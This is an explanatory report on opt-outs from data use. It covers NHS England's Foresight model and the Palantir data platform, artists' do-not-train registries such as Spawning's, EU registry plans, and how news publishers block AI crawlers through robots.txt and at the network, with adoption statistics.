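The joint IT committee of the British Medical Association (BMA) and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) learned of Foresight only after the researchers had trained it. GPs are legally responsible for their patients' records and had supplied them for Covid-19 research. In Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*, David Wrigley of the BMA said it was unclear whether NHS England had followed the correct processes. Kamila Hawthorne, who chairs the RCGP (2025), wanted to be sure that nobody was using the data "beyond its scope, in this case to train an AI programme". The committee asked NHS England to pause the project and refer itself to the ICO. In June 2025, NHS England agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer carried out a review.

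NHS England also defended the project, saying that the researchers worked under a data sharing agreement that a GP advisory group had reviewed, according to Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025). medConfidential found from the published minutes that the group had discussed the agreement in June 2020 and July 2021, more than two years before Foresight's approval. It found no record of the group considering the model.

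Both accounts can be true, because GPs reviewed an agreement for research on Covid-19 and heart disease, while HDR UK, which had authority to approve projects under that agreement, appears to have approved Foresight. NHS England's *AGD minutes 15th May 2025* (2025) record that its data advisory group heard that using data for such a project was "novel". A review in 2021 is weak evidence that GPs accepted a novel use in 2023. NHS England seems to have agreed, because it ended HDR UK's power to approve projects in June 2025. medConfidential reports that the advisory group then looked at the projects HDR UK had approved but not yet started, and declined to support most of them.

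Foresight's future has been unresolved since. medConfidential took its complaint to the ICO in July 2025. NHS England's *AGD minutes 7th August 2025* (2025) record a spoken update and a promise of more. The ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025) shows that in September it released only part of its correspondence with NHS England about the model. NHS England's web page on the project, last edited in July 2025, describes it as "currently paused", and no finding from either review appears to be public. The trained model remains inside the Secure Data Environment. Chris Tomlinson, one of the lead researchers, said when the project became public that the team had not yet tested whether the model had memorised sensitive details.

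### The Federated Data Platform

In November 2023, NHS England awarded the contract for the Federated Data Platform, worth up to £330 million over as long as seven years, to a group of companies led by Palantir. *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* (Powell, 2026) explains that the software sits on top of an organisation's existing systems and gives staff a single view of them. A hospital can use it to match patients on a waiting list with free operating theatres. Each hospital trust and regional health board controls its own version, and NHS England runs a national one for planning. By June 2026, 139 trusts were using it, according to a minister quoted in *Doctors not using Palantir platform despite signing up, says HSCC chair* (Lowden, 2026).

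NHS England has changed its answer on whether patients can opt out of the platform. openDemocracy reports that NHS England promised an opt-out in its first published answer, in August 2023, then ruled one out in a revised version. Later that year, a parliamentary question in the Department of Health and Social Care's *NHS England* (2023) asked why the answer had changed again, from "No" to a statement that the national data opt-out "will always be respected".

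The promise to respect the opt-out is compatible with never applying it. In April 2026 a health minister, Zubir Ahmed, told Parliament in the Department of Health and Social Care's *NHS* (2026) that the platform had no products "which are required to apply the National Data Opt-Out". The reasons vary with the part of the system:

| Where the data is | Why the national data opt-out does not apply, according to the government |
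|---|---|
| A hospital's own version | Staff use confidential information only for patients' direct care |
| NHS England's national version | No product there uses confidential information in a way that the opt-out covers |
| The National Data Integration Tenant, an associated system that NHS England uses to produce national dashboards | The health secretary has issued a Direction that requires the processing |

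The government gave the last two reasons in its reply to a petition, reproduced on repetition.me, that asked for a clear opt-out and a public consultation. *The Direction that does't exist* (thescouseoracle, 2026) reports that the petition closed in July with 33,182 signatures, short of the 100,000 needed for a debate. The petition's organiser argues that the government's justification failed because Ahmed had denied that any Direction switched off the opt-out for the platform. The two answers are consistent if the integration tenant counts as a separate system, but few patients would know to make that distinction.

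The case for a hospital's own version is strong. Gloucestershire Hospitals tells patients that the platform is software for processing data it already holds, for the same purposes as before. Patients have never chosen which company's software schedules their operations, and a hospital that had to keep some people out of its main system might well treat them more slowly or make more mistakes. The national version is harder to defend on the basis of what patients expect, because it exists for planning, one of the two purposes that the opt-out names. But Powell notes that local bodies remove identifying details before they share data nationally, so the limit for de-identified data applies here as it did to Foresight.

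### What Palantir's staff could see

In July 2026 NHS England admitted that one of its data protection impact assessments had misdescribed who could see identifiable records. These assessments set out the risks of using personal data and how an organisation will control them. Palantir staff could view identifiable patient data in part of the platform, and NHS England had not disclosed the whole arrangement. *NHS England admits it hid Palantir’s access to patient data* (Stan, 2026) reports that NHS England conceded the error after a request from the National Data Guardian and apologised "for any confusion this has caused". Many members of the public had written to the Guardian's office about contractors' access, as part of a campaign called Not With My NHS Data.

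The government argues that suppliers need some access to set up and maintain the system. In Parallel Parliament's *NHS*, a minister describes the access as limited, controlled and under the instruction of the NHS body responsible, and denies that NHS England had widened it. NHS England also says that suppliers cannot use the data for their own purposes. The July admission doesn't contradict either claim or show that Palantir misused any records, but people deciding whether to trust the platform had relied on a wrong description of it.

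The affair also made the advice on opting out less clear. The National Data Guardian (2026) removed a passage about the national opt-out and the platform from her statement on contractors' access, saying the passage was outside the statement's scope and "may have caused confusion".

### Opt-outs and objections in 2026

James Frith, the health innovation minister, wrote to the Commons Health and Social Care Committee on 21 August, and the committee published the letter on 2 September as *Correspondence from Minister Frith* (2026). Stanciuc reports that Frith was "concerned about mistrust of Palantir" and thought it was also weakening health professionals' support for the platform. Frith cited about 20,000 extra national opt-outs when NHS England announced the platform in 2023, and about 60,000 more in the four months before his letter.

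Frith attributed the recent rise in opt-outs to media interest, not to anything the programme had done. That is only partly convincing, because the media coverage included the July admission. The rise was small compared with the 2021 surge, when more than 1.3 million people opted out in a single month.

NHS England publishes the official figures on its *National Data Opt-Out open data dashboard*, which divides the number of living people with an opt-out by the number of patients registered with a GP. The rate was 5.40% in January 2024. Adding Frith's 60,000 gives an estimate of about 5.5% for August 2026, or well over three million people, assuming little changed in between. Even if this is off by a tenth of a point, about 19 in 20 registered patients have not opted out.

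Other patients used their right to object under data protection law. The campaign group 38 Degrees coordinated the 44,000 objections filed by the end of September. According to Stanciuc, the objectors want NHS England to stop the platform sharing, storing or using their data, and to pause its use while it considers their requests. Unlike a national opt-out, these objections target the platform itself. NHS England said it would respond under data protection law. Palantir said that it handles data only on the NHS's instructions, and that hospitals using its software had recorded 117,000 additional operations.

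Patients also wrote to their GPs, using a template letter from the campaign group Just Treatment. The group's *NHS patients urge GPs to prevent sharing of data with Palantir's platform* (2026) quotes some of the replies. One surgery told a patient that she could not opt out of the platform and warned that opting out might affect her care. Another offered a Type 1 opt-out, and others pointed to the national opt-out. Campaigners chose these examples, so they don't show how common the confusion was, but the replies resemble the confusion in surgeries over care.data in 2014.

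### Opting out to protest against a supplier

A patient who sets a national opt-out because she distrusts Palantir does not take her records off the platform. Her hospital can still use Palantir's software to book her surgery, and NHS England can still count her in its national planning figures. Her opt-out withdraws her confidential information from research and planning projects that apply it. Most of these have nothing to do with Palantir, so her protest mainly harms the researchers running them. Understanding Patient Data, which works on public attitudes to health records, noted the same mismatch when people first suggested opting out over the choice of supplier. Some warned that opting out wouldn't keep anyone's data off the platform, and others that mass opt-outs could damage the planning of services.

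The protest can still work as a signal, since ministers watch the opt-out rate, as Frith's letter shows. But the signal is crude, because some of the 60,000 probably believed they were leaving the platform. Those people didn't get what they wanted, and they gave up something they may not have meant to.

GPs may have more leverage than individual patients, since they control the records in their surgeries. One practice, in a reply quoted by Just Treatment, said it would withhold its data unless sharing was appropriate or required by law. A single refusal like this withholds thousands of records, including those of patients who would have been happy to share. Some hospital doctors have also refused to use the platform. Layla Moran, who chairs the health committee, said at a hearing in June that clinicians were choosing not to use it because Palantir runs it. The minister called this "not factual"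 and cited the number of trusts that had gone live. Moran replied that both could be true.

### The contract decision

The contract began in March 2024 with a three-year commitment, so NHS England could have let it end in March 2027. Two parliamentary committees had urged the government to end it, but on 16 November 2026 Frith told MPs that it would run until March 2029, two years short of the maximum. Stan (2026), in *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*, reports that the search for a successor will start in the second half of 2027 and take about 18 months.

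The government had concluded that switching suppliers within four months would be too disruptive, according to a Financial Times report cited in Novara Media's *UK Government to Extend Palantir’s NHS Contract by Two Years* (2026). That is plausible for software in use at well over a hundred trusts, though ministers had known the date of the break clause since 2023. Among campaigners, Good Law Project's *WIN* (2026) celebrated the end date, while a committee member quoted in Doctors’ Association UK's *Palantir* (2026) called the extension "a missed opportunity" and pointed out that Palantir might bid again. Frith did not say whether it could bid again.

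It is unclear how much the opt-outs contributed to Frith's decision to seek a new contract. His stated reasons were over-dependence on one supplier and the risk of being locked into its technology, and MPs, doctors' groups and the press were all pressing him at the same time. His August letter suggests he was at least thinking about the opt-outs. A new supplier might satisfy people who object to Palantir, but it would not change what the opt-out covers. The government says recommendations from a 2025 public engagement exercise will shape changes to the national data opt-out.

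## Artists' do-not-train registries

NHS England keeps a single list of patients' refusals and can apply it to the records it holds. Artists who objected to image generators in 2022 had nothing similar. The developers had gathered pictures from all over the web, usually without knowing who had made them. In response, Spawning, a company that Mat Dryhurst and the musician Holly Herndon founded in September 2022, created the Do Not Train Registry, a list of images and websites whose owners do not want AI developers to train on them. Developers can check the list before training, but the registry does not require them to.

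### How the registry works

An image generator learns from pictures paired with captions. Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released in August 2022, learned from part of LAION-5B, a public data set of about 5.8 billion such pairs. Spawning's *Opt-outs that Work in the World of AI Data Scraping* describes LAION-5B as a table in which each row holds an image's web address, a caption and a few scores, such as the probability that the image has a watermark. The table doesn't contain the pictures themselves. The non-profit LAION built it by extracting image links from Common Crawl's archive of web pages.

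A developer who trains on LAION-5B runs software that downloads whatever is at each address in the dataset. The software does not open the page where the picture appeared, so it usually doesn't read the site's robots.txt. The dataset doesn't record that page either, which makes it hard to find out who owns a picture. The picture at an address may also have changed. In Spawning's example, an address that once returned a picture of a cactus later returns one of a platypus.

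Spawning designed the registry for use at the moment of download:

1. An artist goes to Have I Been Trained, Spawning's website for searching LAION-5B. According to Xataka On's *‘Have I Been Trained?’ Is a Site That Helps You Find Out*, she can upload a picture to find identical and similar ones, enter a website's domain, or search the captions for a word.
2. She selects the images that are hers and adds them to the registry. If she has her own website, she can register the whole domain instead, after sending an email from an official address to prove that she owns it. This also covers anything she puts on the site later. For a picture that is on someone else's site and not in LAION-5B, she can use a browser extension.
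3. A developer runs a list of addresses through Data Diligence, Spawning's software package for checking them, and gets back only the addresses that nobody has opted out.
4. The developer downloads the remaining images and trains on them.

Because the check comes just before the download, artists can opt out years after LAION compiled its table and still keep their work out of the next model. This is an advantage over a rule that crawlers read only when they first copy the page.

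### The Stable Diffusion 3 opt-out

In December 2022 Stability AI agreed to respect the registry when training Stable Diffusion 3, as MIT Technology Review's *Artists can now opt out of the next version of Stable Diffusion* (2022) reported. The promise was voluntary. Emad Mostaque, then the company's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that "there is no legal reason for this we believe", according to VentureBeat. He was curious how models trained on different data would differ and expected most people to opt in eventually. In evidence to the US Congress in May 2023, Stability AI (2023) repeated the promise for "upcoming" releases and maintained that training was fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's permission.

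The opt-out deadline was 3 March 2023, and Spawning then announced 80 million opt-outs. Artists had marked very few of these images one by one, although The Decoder's *Artists remove 80 million images from Stable Diffusion 3 training data* credited the opt-outs to them. Open Future's *Spawning.ai announces to have collected opt-out requests for 80 million artworks* (2023) reports that people marked a little over 40,000 artworks through Have I Been Trained. The remaining opt-outs, more than 79 million, came through partners, including ArtStation, where artists post their portfolios, and Shutterstock, which licenses stock images.

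The individually marked images were therefore about 0.05% of the total. The Decoder reports that the partner platforms either let artists opt out or excluded images by default, but it doesn't say how many images were excluded each way. So the 79 million include companies' decisions as well as artists' own. In June 2021, by contrast, more than a million patients in England each registered their own refusal. The 80 million figure is good evidence that a few large platforms were willing to cooperate, but much weaker evidence of how many artists objected.

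The Decoder put the opt-outs at about 3% of the more than two billion images behind Stable Diffusion. AI as Normal Technology's *Artists can now opt out of generative AI. It's not enough* uses a figure of 2.3 billion images, which makes the share 3.5%. Both percentages may be too high, because the 80 million opted-out images were from the whole of LAION-5B, and Stable Diffusion had used less than half of it. If the opt-outs were spread evenly across the data set, they would have made up about 1.4% of the images Stable Diffusion used.

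The loss was not random. A random loss of that size would barely affect a model, but an artist who withdrew most of her work might well have made her style harder to imitate. The Decoder wrote that Stable Diffusion 3 might no longer reproduce some artists' styles without extra training.

Stability AI seems to have kept its promise. In February 2024, when it announced Stable Diffusion 3, Spawning's *In the EU, Opt-outs Are the Way Forward* stated that the company had removed registered images from the training data of both that model and Stable Cascade, another of its image generators. Spawning had worked with Stability AI on the removal, so it was in a position to know, but it also had an interest in reporting success. No outside researcher appears to have checked, which would require the list of addresses that Stability AI used. Even a complete removal would have missed copies of the same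 pictures at addresses outside the registry.

### Objections and Spawning's reply

AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter by researchers, objected that the process put the burden on artists. In early 2023 they had to upload their images one at a time and select the matches. At a minute per image and $15 an hour, opting out 100 million images would take $25 million of artists' time, about a quarter of the money Stability AI had raised by then. Artists spent far less time than that because platforms opted out nearly all of the images in bulk. By the same arithmetic, the 40,000 individual opt-outs took about 670 hours, worth $10,000. This low total doesn't refute the objection, though, since the effort may be one reason so few people marked their own images.

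Many artists also did not know that developers were using their work. AI as Normal Technology argued that developers would have left out far more images if they had needed to notify artists and get their consent. The Decoder reported that some artists wanted an opt-in for this reason, and disliked having to register on a website and hand over more data to leave a data set they had never agreed to join.

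Other owners mark their work in ways that a registry does not record. *How Do Data Owners Say No*, a study of an image data set called DataComp, estimates that at least 122 million of the data set's 12.8 billion samples show some sign of a copyright notice. A copyright notice asserts the owner's rights but doesn't refuse AI training, and some of these owners might not mind it. Software that checks only a registry would ignore their notices.

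A more basic problem is that each copy of an image has its own web address and needs its own opt-out, and new copies can appear after the artist has finished opting out. Spawning acknowledges that nobody can register a single opt-out for every image that looks like a given one.

The registry also does not affect models that already exist. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion as open-source software, so people who downloaded the 2022 version could keep using it even if artists opted out in 2023. Users can also train a released model further on images they choose, including those whose artists have opted out. Techniques such as DreamBooth need only a small set of images to teach a model a new subject.

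Spawning did not claim to have solved these problems. Dryhurst told VentureBeat that complete enforcement was impossible, "as technically anyone could scrape the web". But he expected most people to use a few models from large organisations, and saw no reason why those organisations would refuse a ready-made opt-out list. He called the arrangement with Stability AI a "great opportunity to set a precedent". Artists would state their wishes once and Spawning would pass them on to every developer, which would also save developers work.

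This was a reasonable argument in 2022, when Stability AI was one of the best-known developers of image generators and had agreed within months. But it depended on other companies following. In February 2024 Spawning could still name only Stability AI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, as examples of partners, though it predicted that other big developers would join them. A month later it warned that the largest companies might each create their own opt-out system, as Google and Meta had begun to do. Artists would then have to refuse each company separately, which the registry was meant to prevent. OpenAI announced its own system, Media Manager, that May.

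### DeviantArt's noai tag

The online art community DeviantArt took a different approach that needs no central list. When software requests a file, the server's reply begins with lines of information called headers. By default, DeviantArt adds a header containing the word "noai" to every work it hosts, so its artists do not have to do anything. DeviantArt hosts more than 370 million artworks, according to AI as Normal Technology, so this default could cover more than four times as many works as the Stable Diffusion 3 opt-out.

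The tag works only if the downloading software checks for it. Spawning's *One Size Does Not Fit All* reports that img2dataset, the most common tool for downloading image data sets, obeys such headers by default, but the person running it can switch that off. The software reads the header only after requesting the file, so DeviantArt pays to send a picture that the developer then discards. Spawning estimates that such traffic can cost a large site thousands of dollars a month.

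Spawning compares the available methods to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that another slice may cover:

| Method | Who can use it | When the developer's software checks it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image address in the registry | Anyone who finds the picture online | Before download | Copies at other addresses |
| Whole domain in the registry | The site's owner | Before download | Works on other sites, including videos embedded from YouTube |
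| ai.txt, a file like robots.txt that Spawning proposed for AI training | The site's owner | Before download | Works on other sites |
| noai header | Whoever runs the server | After download | Copies on other servers |
| C2PA metadata, a signed record inside the file | The maker, when creating or re-uploading the file | After download | Copies on sites that strip the record, such as X and Pinterest |

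An artist who posts mainly on social media can use few of these methods. She does not control the server, and the site may strip the record from her files, so she has to opt out her pictures one at a time with the browser extension.

### The registry since 2024

Spawning has shifted its attention to data that needs no opt-out. In 2024 it released Public Domain 12M, a set of 12.4 million images that are in the public domain or that their owners have released for any use. Its blog posts from the end of that year are about this data set and an image generator for artists to adapt. As of October 2025, the newest post was from December 2024.

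Spawning last released the registry's checking software in October 2024, according to *Spawning Data Diligence*, an entry in a catalogue of data-licensing projects. In September 2025 it added a feature called Face Reveal to Have I Been Trained. But by April 2026 the public site was under maintenance, according to *Spawning Do Not Train Registry* in the same catalogue. Artists therefore could not rely on the site to register a refusal that spring, though Spawning may not have abandoned the registry, and developers may still be able to query the list.

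It is unclear how large the registry is now or which developers use it. The 2023 figure of 80 million counted only opt-outs for Stable Diffusion 3, and Stability AI and Hugging Face are still the only well-known companies that Spawning has linked to the list. Few site owners seem to have adopted ai.txt, whose contents Spawning also passes to developers. In July 2026, */ai.txt*, by the news industry standards body IPTC, found the file at 4 of 502 news publishers. News publishers have other ways to refuse, so this is only weak evidence about artists' sites.

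When NHS Digital replaced its opt-out system in 2018, it carried patients' Type 2 opt-outs over to the new one. No institution has a duty to transfer artists' opt-outs if Spawning closes its registry, which is one argument for a public registry.

### Plans for a public registry in Europe

The EU has more reason than most governments to build a do-not-train registry, because its copyright law lets rightholders refuse text and data mining but doesn't say where to record the refusal. In May 2025 the EU's Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO) published a study of the available opt-out tools, including Spawning's, for which University of Turin researchers interviewed 30 experts. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that the office considered none of the tools ideal, especially because none came with enforcement. In the presentation *GenAI and copyright*, EUIPO official Temmink (2025) suggests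 that public authorities could help by bringing opt-outs together in a "federated" database, meaning separate databases that work as one.

The European Commission had already invited bids that February for a study of a central registry, and published the results in July 2026. Preiss (2026) reports in *EU study backs copyright registry pilot for AI training opt-outs* that the study found an EU-wide registry technically feasible. The study proposed starting with a pilot in which a central search tool would connect to the industry or national bodies that register opt-outs.

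The proposed registry would identify a work by its content instead of its web address. Wolters Kluwer's *TDM registry* explains that software would compute a fingerprint, a short code derived from the file, using an international standard called ISCC. The rightholder would register the fingerprint and mark it as opted out. A developer would compute the fingerprint of each downloaded file and look it up. Copies of a picture have matching or very similar fingerprints, so one opt-out could cover even cropped or compressed copies on sites the artist doesn't know about.

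This would fix the worst flaw in Spawning's list, but the developer has to download a file before computing its fingerprint, so websites would again pay to send files that developers then throw away. The study therefore also describes a check of whole sites before crawling. Matching errors could also let refused pictures into the training data or remove pictures whose makers had no objection. In *DECORAIT* (2023), Balan, Black and colleagues describe a prototype registry that recognises altered copies of an image. They found it hard to set a similarity cutoff that works across a very large collection, so they trained a second model to verify each match.

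The registry's operator will also need to deal with false claims. In 2023 Spawning reviewed each copyright claim by hand, which would be very difficult to do for hundreds of millions of works. According to the study, as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study*, the EU registry would not "adjudicate ownership", though the study does discuss ways to resolve disputes.

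Registration would have to remain optional, because copyright in Europe arises without any formality and international treaties limit what governments can require of authors. In its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), the Commission describes the registry as a "complementary" way to reserve rights. A developer who checked only the registry would therefore miss refusals that artists expressed elsewhere, such as in a noai header.

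STM, an association of academic publishers, objects in *EU Commission publishes feasibility study on TDM right reservation registry* that the system would be expensive to build and maintain, and that AI companies might not comply. Compliance was also uncertain with Spawning's registry, although a developer in the EU would have to consider the law as well as its reputation. The UK government considered a do-not-train registry in its December 2024 consultation. Pinsent Masons reports that the government shelved the wider plan after respondents warned that opting out would heavily burden individual creators and small firms.

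Europe has one working public registry, CommonsDB, but it is a pilot that lists public-domain works, which anyone may use. It held its final conference at the EUIPO's headquarters in Alicante in September 2026. In *From a Registry to a Registry Ecosystem*, Keller and Posth (2026) draw on the pilot's first 18 months to propose a network of certified registries in which public institutions would play a part. They write that creators still cannot be sure that their opt-outs will reach the developers legally required to honour them. Posth has a stake in the proposal because he works for Liccium, whose technology was among the tools compared in the EUIPO study.

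The Commission has not yet committed to the pilot. The Hellenic Copyright Organization's *New study on the establishment of an EU-level text and data mining* reports that the Commission will consider its next steps alongside the EUIPO's work. In *Key Issues* (2026), an October 2026 response to a Commission consultation, Creative Commons, the non-profit behind the Creative Commons licences, was still asking for an agreed opt-out standard and an EU registry of opt-outs.

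## How publishers block AI crawlers, and how many do

News publishers run their own websites, so they can refuse AI crawlers directly instead of relying on a registry like Spawning's. Most do this with robots.txt, which asks crawlers to stay away, and some also set their servers to block them. About four in five of the largest news sites in the US and UK refuse at least one AI training crawler. The share is closer to half among publishers of all sizes. About one in six of the most popular websites of all kinds refuses GPTBot.

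### The Robots Exclusion Protocol

Martijn Koster devised the protocol behind robots.txt in 1994, mainly so that site owners could stop crawlers from overloading their servers. Koster, Illyes and colleagues, in *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, set out the current version, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2022 as RFC 9309. The file sits at a fixed address on the site and groups its rules under the names of crawlers. A short one might look like this:

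```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: Googlebot
Allow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
```

Each crawler has a name that its operator chooses. Before fetching pages, the crawler downloads the file, finds the group under its name and follows the rules there. GPTBot's group disallows a single slash, which stands for every page on the site, so GPTBot should fetch nothing. ClaudeBot, which collects training data for Anthropic, has no group here, so it follows the asterisk group and may fetch everything outside the drafts folder. An editor could easily miss that Googlebot may fetch the drafts too, because a crawler with its own group ignores the asterisk group.

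A crawler may fetch a whole site if the robots.txt file has neither a group of rules for that crawler nor an asterisk group, which covers crawlers not named elsewhere in the file. A publisher who wants to keep out AI companies but not search engines therefore has to name every AI crawler, including new ones as they appear. In November 2026 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI backed a proposed robots.txt signal for refusing AI training, which could save publishers much of this work. Compliance would still be voluntary (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*).

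The protocol cannot force crawlers to comply, and some operators ignore the file. Koster and colleagues write that the rules "are not a form of access authorization" and advise owners who need to control access to use a security measure such as a password.

A company may also use several names for different purposes. OpenAI collects training data with GPTBot, builds its search index with OAI-SearchBot, and fetches pages at a user's request with ChatGPT-User. Google collects pages for its search engine with Googlebot, and no crawler uses the name Google-Extended. A rule for Google-Extended asks Google not to train future Gemini models on those pages or use them to ground Gemini's answers. The rule doesn't cover AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows with its search results (Tobitt, 2026, *Eight in ten of world’s biggest news websites now block AI training*). To stay out of those summaries,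 a publisher would have to block Googlebot and so give up its place in Google Search.

### Blocking at the network

A publisher can also refuse to send the page. Its own server, or a company such as Cloudflare that handles its traffic, checks each request and answers unwanted ones with an error message or a puzzle. Cloudflare can also send fake pages. These measures work whether or not the crawler's operator cooperates, but the software has to recognise the crawler by its declared name, internet address or behaviour. A crawler that uses a false name and an unfamiliar address may get through.

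Some publishers turn to network blocking after robots.txt fails to keep crawlers out. Nakashima (2026), in *AI bots ignored our "do not enter" sign*, describes a local newsroom in the San Francisco Bay Area that did so. But network blocking can't fully replace robots.txt. Googlebot serves both search and AI, so a server can only admit it or refuse it for every purpose. A publisher who wants to appear in Google's search results but keep its content out of Gemini training still needs the Google-Extended rule in robots.txt.

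*Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) measured how common network blocking was in October 2024. The researchers visited the 10,000 most popular websites with an ordinary browser, then repeated the visits under the names of two Anthropic crawlers. 1,433 sites (14%) accepted the browser but refused the crawlers. Only 35 of those sites also barred the crawlers in robots.txt. The true share was probably higher than 14%, since another 15% of sites refused their software under any name. So counts of robots.txt files, which make up most of the evidence on publishers, miss many refusals.

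Firewalls can also distort the counts. If a site's firewall rejects a crawler's request for robots.txt, the protocol treats the file as missing and allows the crawler to fetch anything. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026) first counted such sites as refusing every crawler and reported that 25.2% of popular sites blocked GPTBot. Four days later it set aside 715 of these sites, which lowered the figure to 16.8%. The correction follows the protocol, but the owners of those sites probably did not mean to give AI companies free access. Some may have wanted to keep out all automated visitors, and others may not have known what their firewall was doing.

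### How refusals grew from 2023

OpenAI published GPTBot's name, with instructions for blocking it, on 7 August 2023. Google introduced Google-Extended on 28 September. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford University, checked archived robots.txt files for the 15 most widely used online news sources in each of ten countries. By the end of 2023, 48% of these sites blocked OpenAI and 24% blocked Google's AI crawler. The share blocking OpenAI ranged from 79% in the US to 20% in Mexico and Poland. Newspapers and magazines with a print history blocked it more often (57%) than outlets that started online (31%). No site that had started blocking either company reversed that decision during 2023.

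In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) followed a much larger group, about 3,200 news sites that a ratings organisation considers reputable. The share refusing at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to 50% in January 2024, then more slowly to nearly 60% in May 2025. The share refusing GPTBot stopped growing in May 2024, at about 52%. After that, sites added other names to their files. The share refusing anthropic-ai, for example, went from 11% to 43% in the following year.

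Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, measured how much training data such refusals affected. They traced the text in three public training collections (C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma), all drawn from Common Crawl, back to its websites. Their sample of about 14,000 domains combined the largest sources in each collection with 10,000 chosen at random. For each domain, they gathered monthly archived copies of robots.txt and the terms of service from 2016 to April 2024. They measured the text in tokens, the short pieces of words that language models process, and counted a token as restricted if its website completely barred at least one of seven organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Common Crawl.

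In mid-2023 about 1% of the tokens in the full collections were restricted. By April 2024 the share had risen to 5–7%. For the largest sources, it had risen from under 3% to 20–33%. The increase was greater there because the largest sources are mostly news sites, forums and encyclopedias, and news sites in particular had begun to refuse AI crawlers. Most of the remaining domains belong to small organisations, bloggers and shops, few of which had restrictions.

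These percentages overstate what any one developer lost, because a token counts as restricted even if its website bars only one company. Among C4's largest sources, 25.9% of tokens came from sites that barred OpenAI, 9.8% from sites that barred Google's AI crawler, and 4.1% from sites that barred Meta. The refusals also removed nothing from C4 itself, which dates from a 2019 crawl.

Few websites block some companies' crawlers, probably more from ignorance than acceptance. Longpre and colleagues think that many site owners did not know about the smaller developers or could not keep their lists up to date. They found that 4.5% of websites blocked anthropic-ai or Claude-Web, names that Anthropic said were not its own, but not Anthropic's ClaudeBot. Errors were still common in January 2026, when Anthony Katsur, who runs the advertising standards body IAB Tech Lab, told publishers that his staff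 had found many typos and faulty settings in their files, Tobitt reports.

Many more sites restricted crawling in their terms of service than in robots.txt. About 45% of C4's tokens came from sites whose terms restricted crawling, but some of those terms predate the current AI industry, and terms that mention generative AI became common only in 2024. Longpre and colleagues do not claim that sites without restrictions had consented.

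### Counts from 2025 and 2026

The highest recent figures come from the largest news sites. BuzzStream's *Which News Sites Block AI Crawlers in 2025?* covers the 50 most visited news sites in the US and the 50 most visited in the UK, excluding duplicates. It found that 79% blocked at least one training crawler and 71% blocked at least one crawler that fetches pages for live answers. In February 2024, the trade publication Press Gazette found that 61 of 106 large news sites in the two countries (58%) blocked an AI crawler of any kind. The two counts used slightly different lists of sites, so the rise is approximate.

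Similar shares of the American and British sites blocked training crawlers (81% and 77%), but 58% of the American sites blocked Google-Extended, compared with only 29% of the British ones. BuzzStream could not explain the gap.

In July 2026, FT Strategies, the Financial Times's consultancy, read the files of 70 large publishers picked to show a range of practices. It found that 57 completely barred at least one AI crawler. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals* reports that 50.9% of about 500 publishers of many sizes barred no AI crawlers in 2026. Outside publishing, *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 3.2% of young software and finance companies in a random sample from October 2026 barred at least one training crawler.

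| Count | Sites | Date | CCBot | GPTBot | Google-Extended | OAI-SearchBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BuzzStream | Nearly 100 top US and UK news sites | Reported January 2026 | 75% | 62% | 46% | 49% |
| FT Strategies | 70 large publishers | July 2026 | Not given | 56% | 47% | 23% |
| Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues | About 3,200 reputable news sites | May 2025 | 48% | 52% | 44% | Not given |
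| IPTC | About 500 publishers | 2026 | 41% | 38% | 30% | 20% |
| AnswerIndex | 6,368 of the 10,000 most popular sites | November 2026 | 18% | 17% | Not given | 7% |
| Mehri and colleagues | 569 startups | October 2026 | 2% | 2% | Not given | Under 1% |

Estimates of how many publishers block AI crawlers vary mostly because they cover different sites. Most of the biggest news brands block them, but most publishers do not. The ranking of crawlers by how often they are blocked varies less. Publishers block CCBot and GPTBot more often than Google-Extended, and in most counts they block OpenAI's training crawler about twice as often as its search crawler, or more, though BuzzStream found a smaller gap.

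Publishers also tend to block many AI crawlers or none. In IPTC's count, about half the sites blocked none of the 63 crawlers on its list, while 24% blocked 21 or more. A site that blocks that many has probably copied a ready-made list. The publisher is still refusing AI crawling, but the copied list is weak evidence of its opinion of any particular company it blocks.

In 2026 some large publishers switched to blocking AI crawlers by default. Reuters and Time now refuse any AI crawler they have not approved, according to *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* (Southern, 2026). The Wall Street Journal began to disallow bots by default in November, according to *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (Deck, 2026). In the example file above, this would mean disallowing every crawler under the asterisk and then naming the few that are allowed.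 This is close to an opt-in rule, since a new AI company has to ask before it crawls. Publishers also don't have to learn each new crawler's name.

### Reputable and misinformation sites

Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues started with 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites, as rated by Media Bias/Fact Check, and searched their robots.txt files for 63 AI crawler names. Among sites with a valid file, 60.0% of the reputable sites disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Reputable sites listed an average of 15.5 AI crawlers, and misinformation sites listed fewer than one.

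In June 2024, the press reported that PerplexityBot, the crawler of the AI search company Perplexity, disregarded robots.txt. The next month, apparently in response, 26 of the reputable sites went from partly allowing the crawler to barring it completely.

Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues raise the possibility that models will learn from a worse mix of sources if AI companies respect these files, but they did not examine any training data. Developers also filter what they collect, so a site that allows every crawler may still contribute little to a model.

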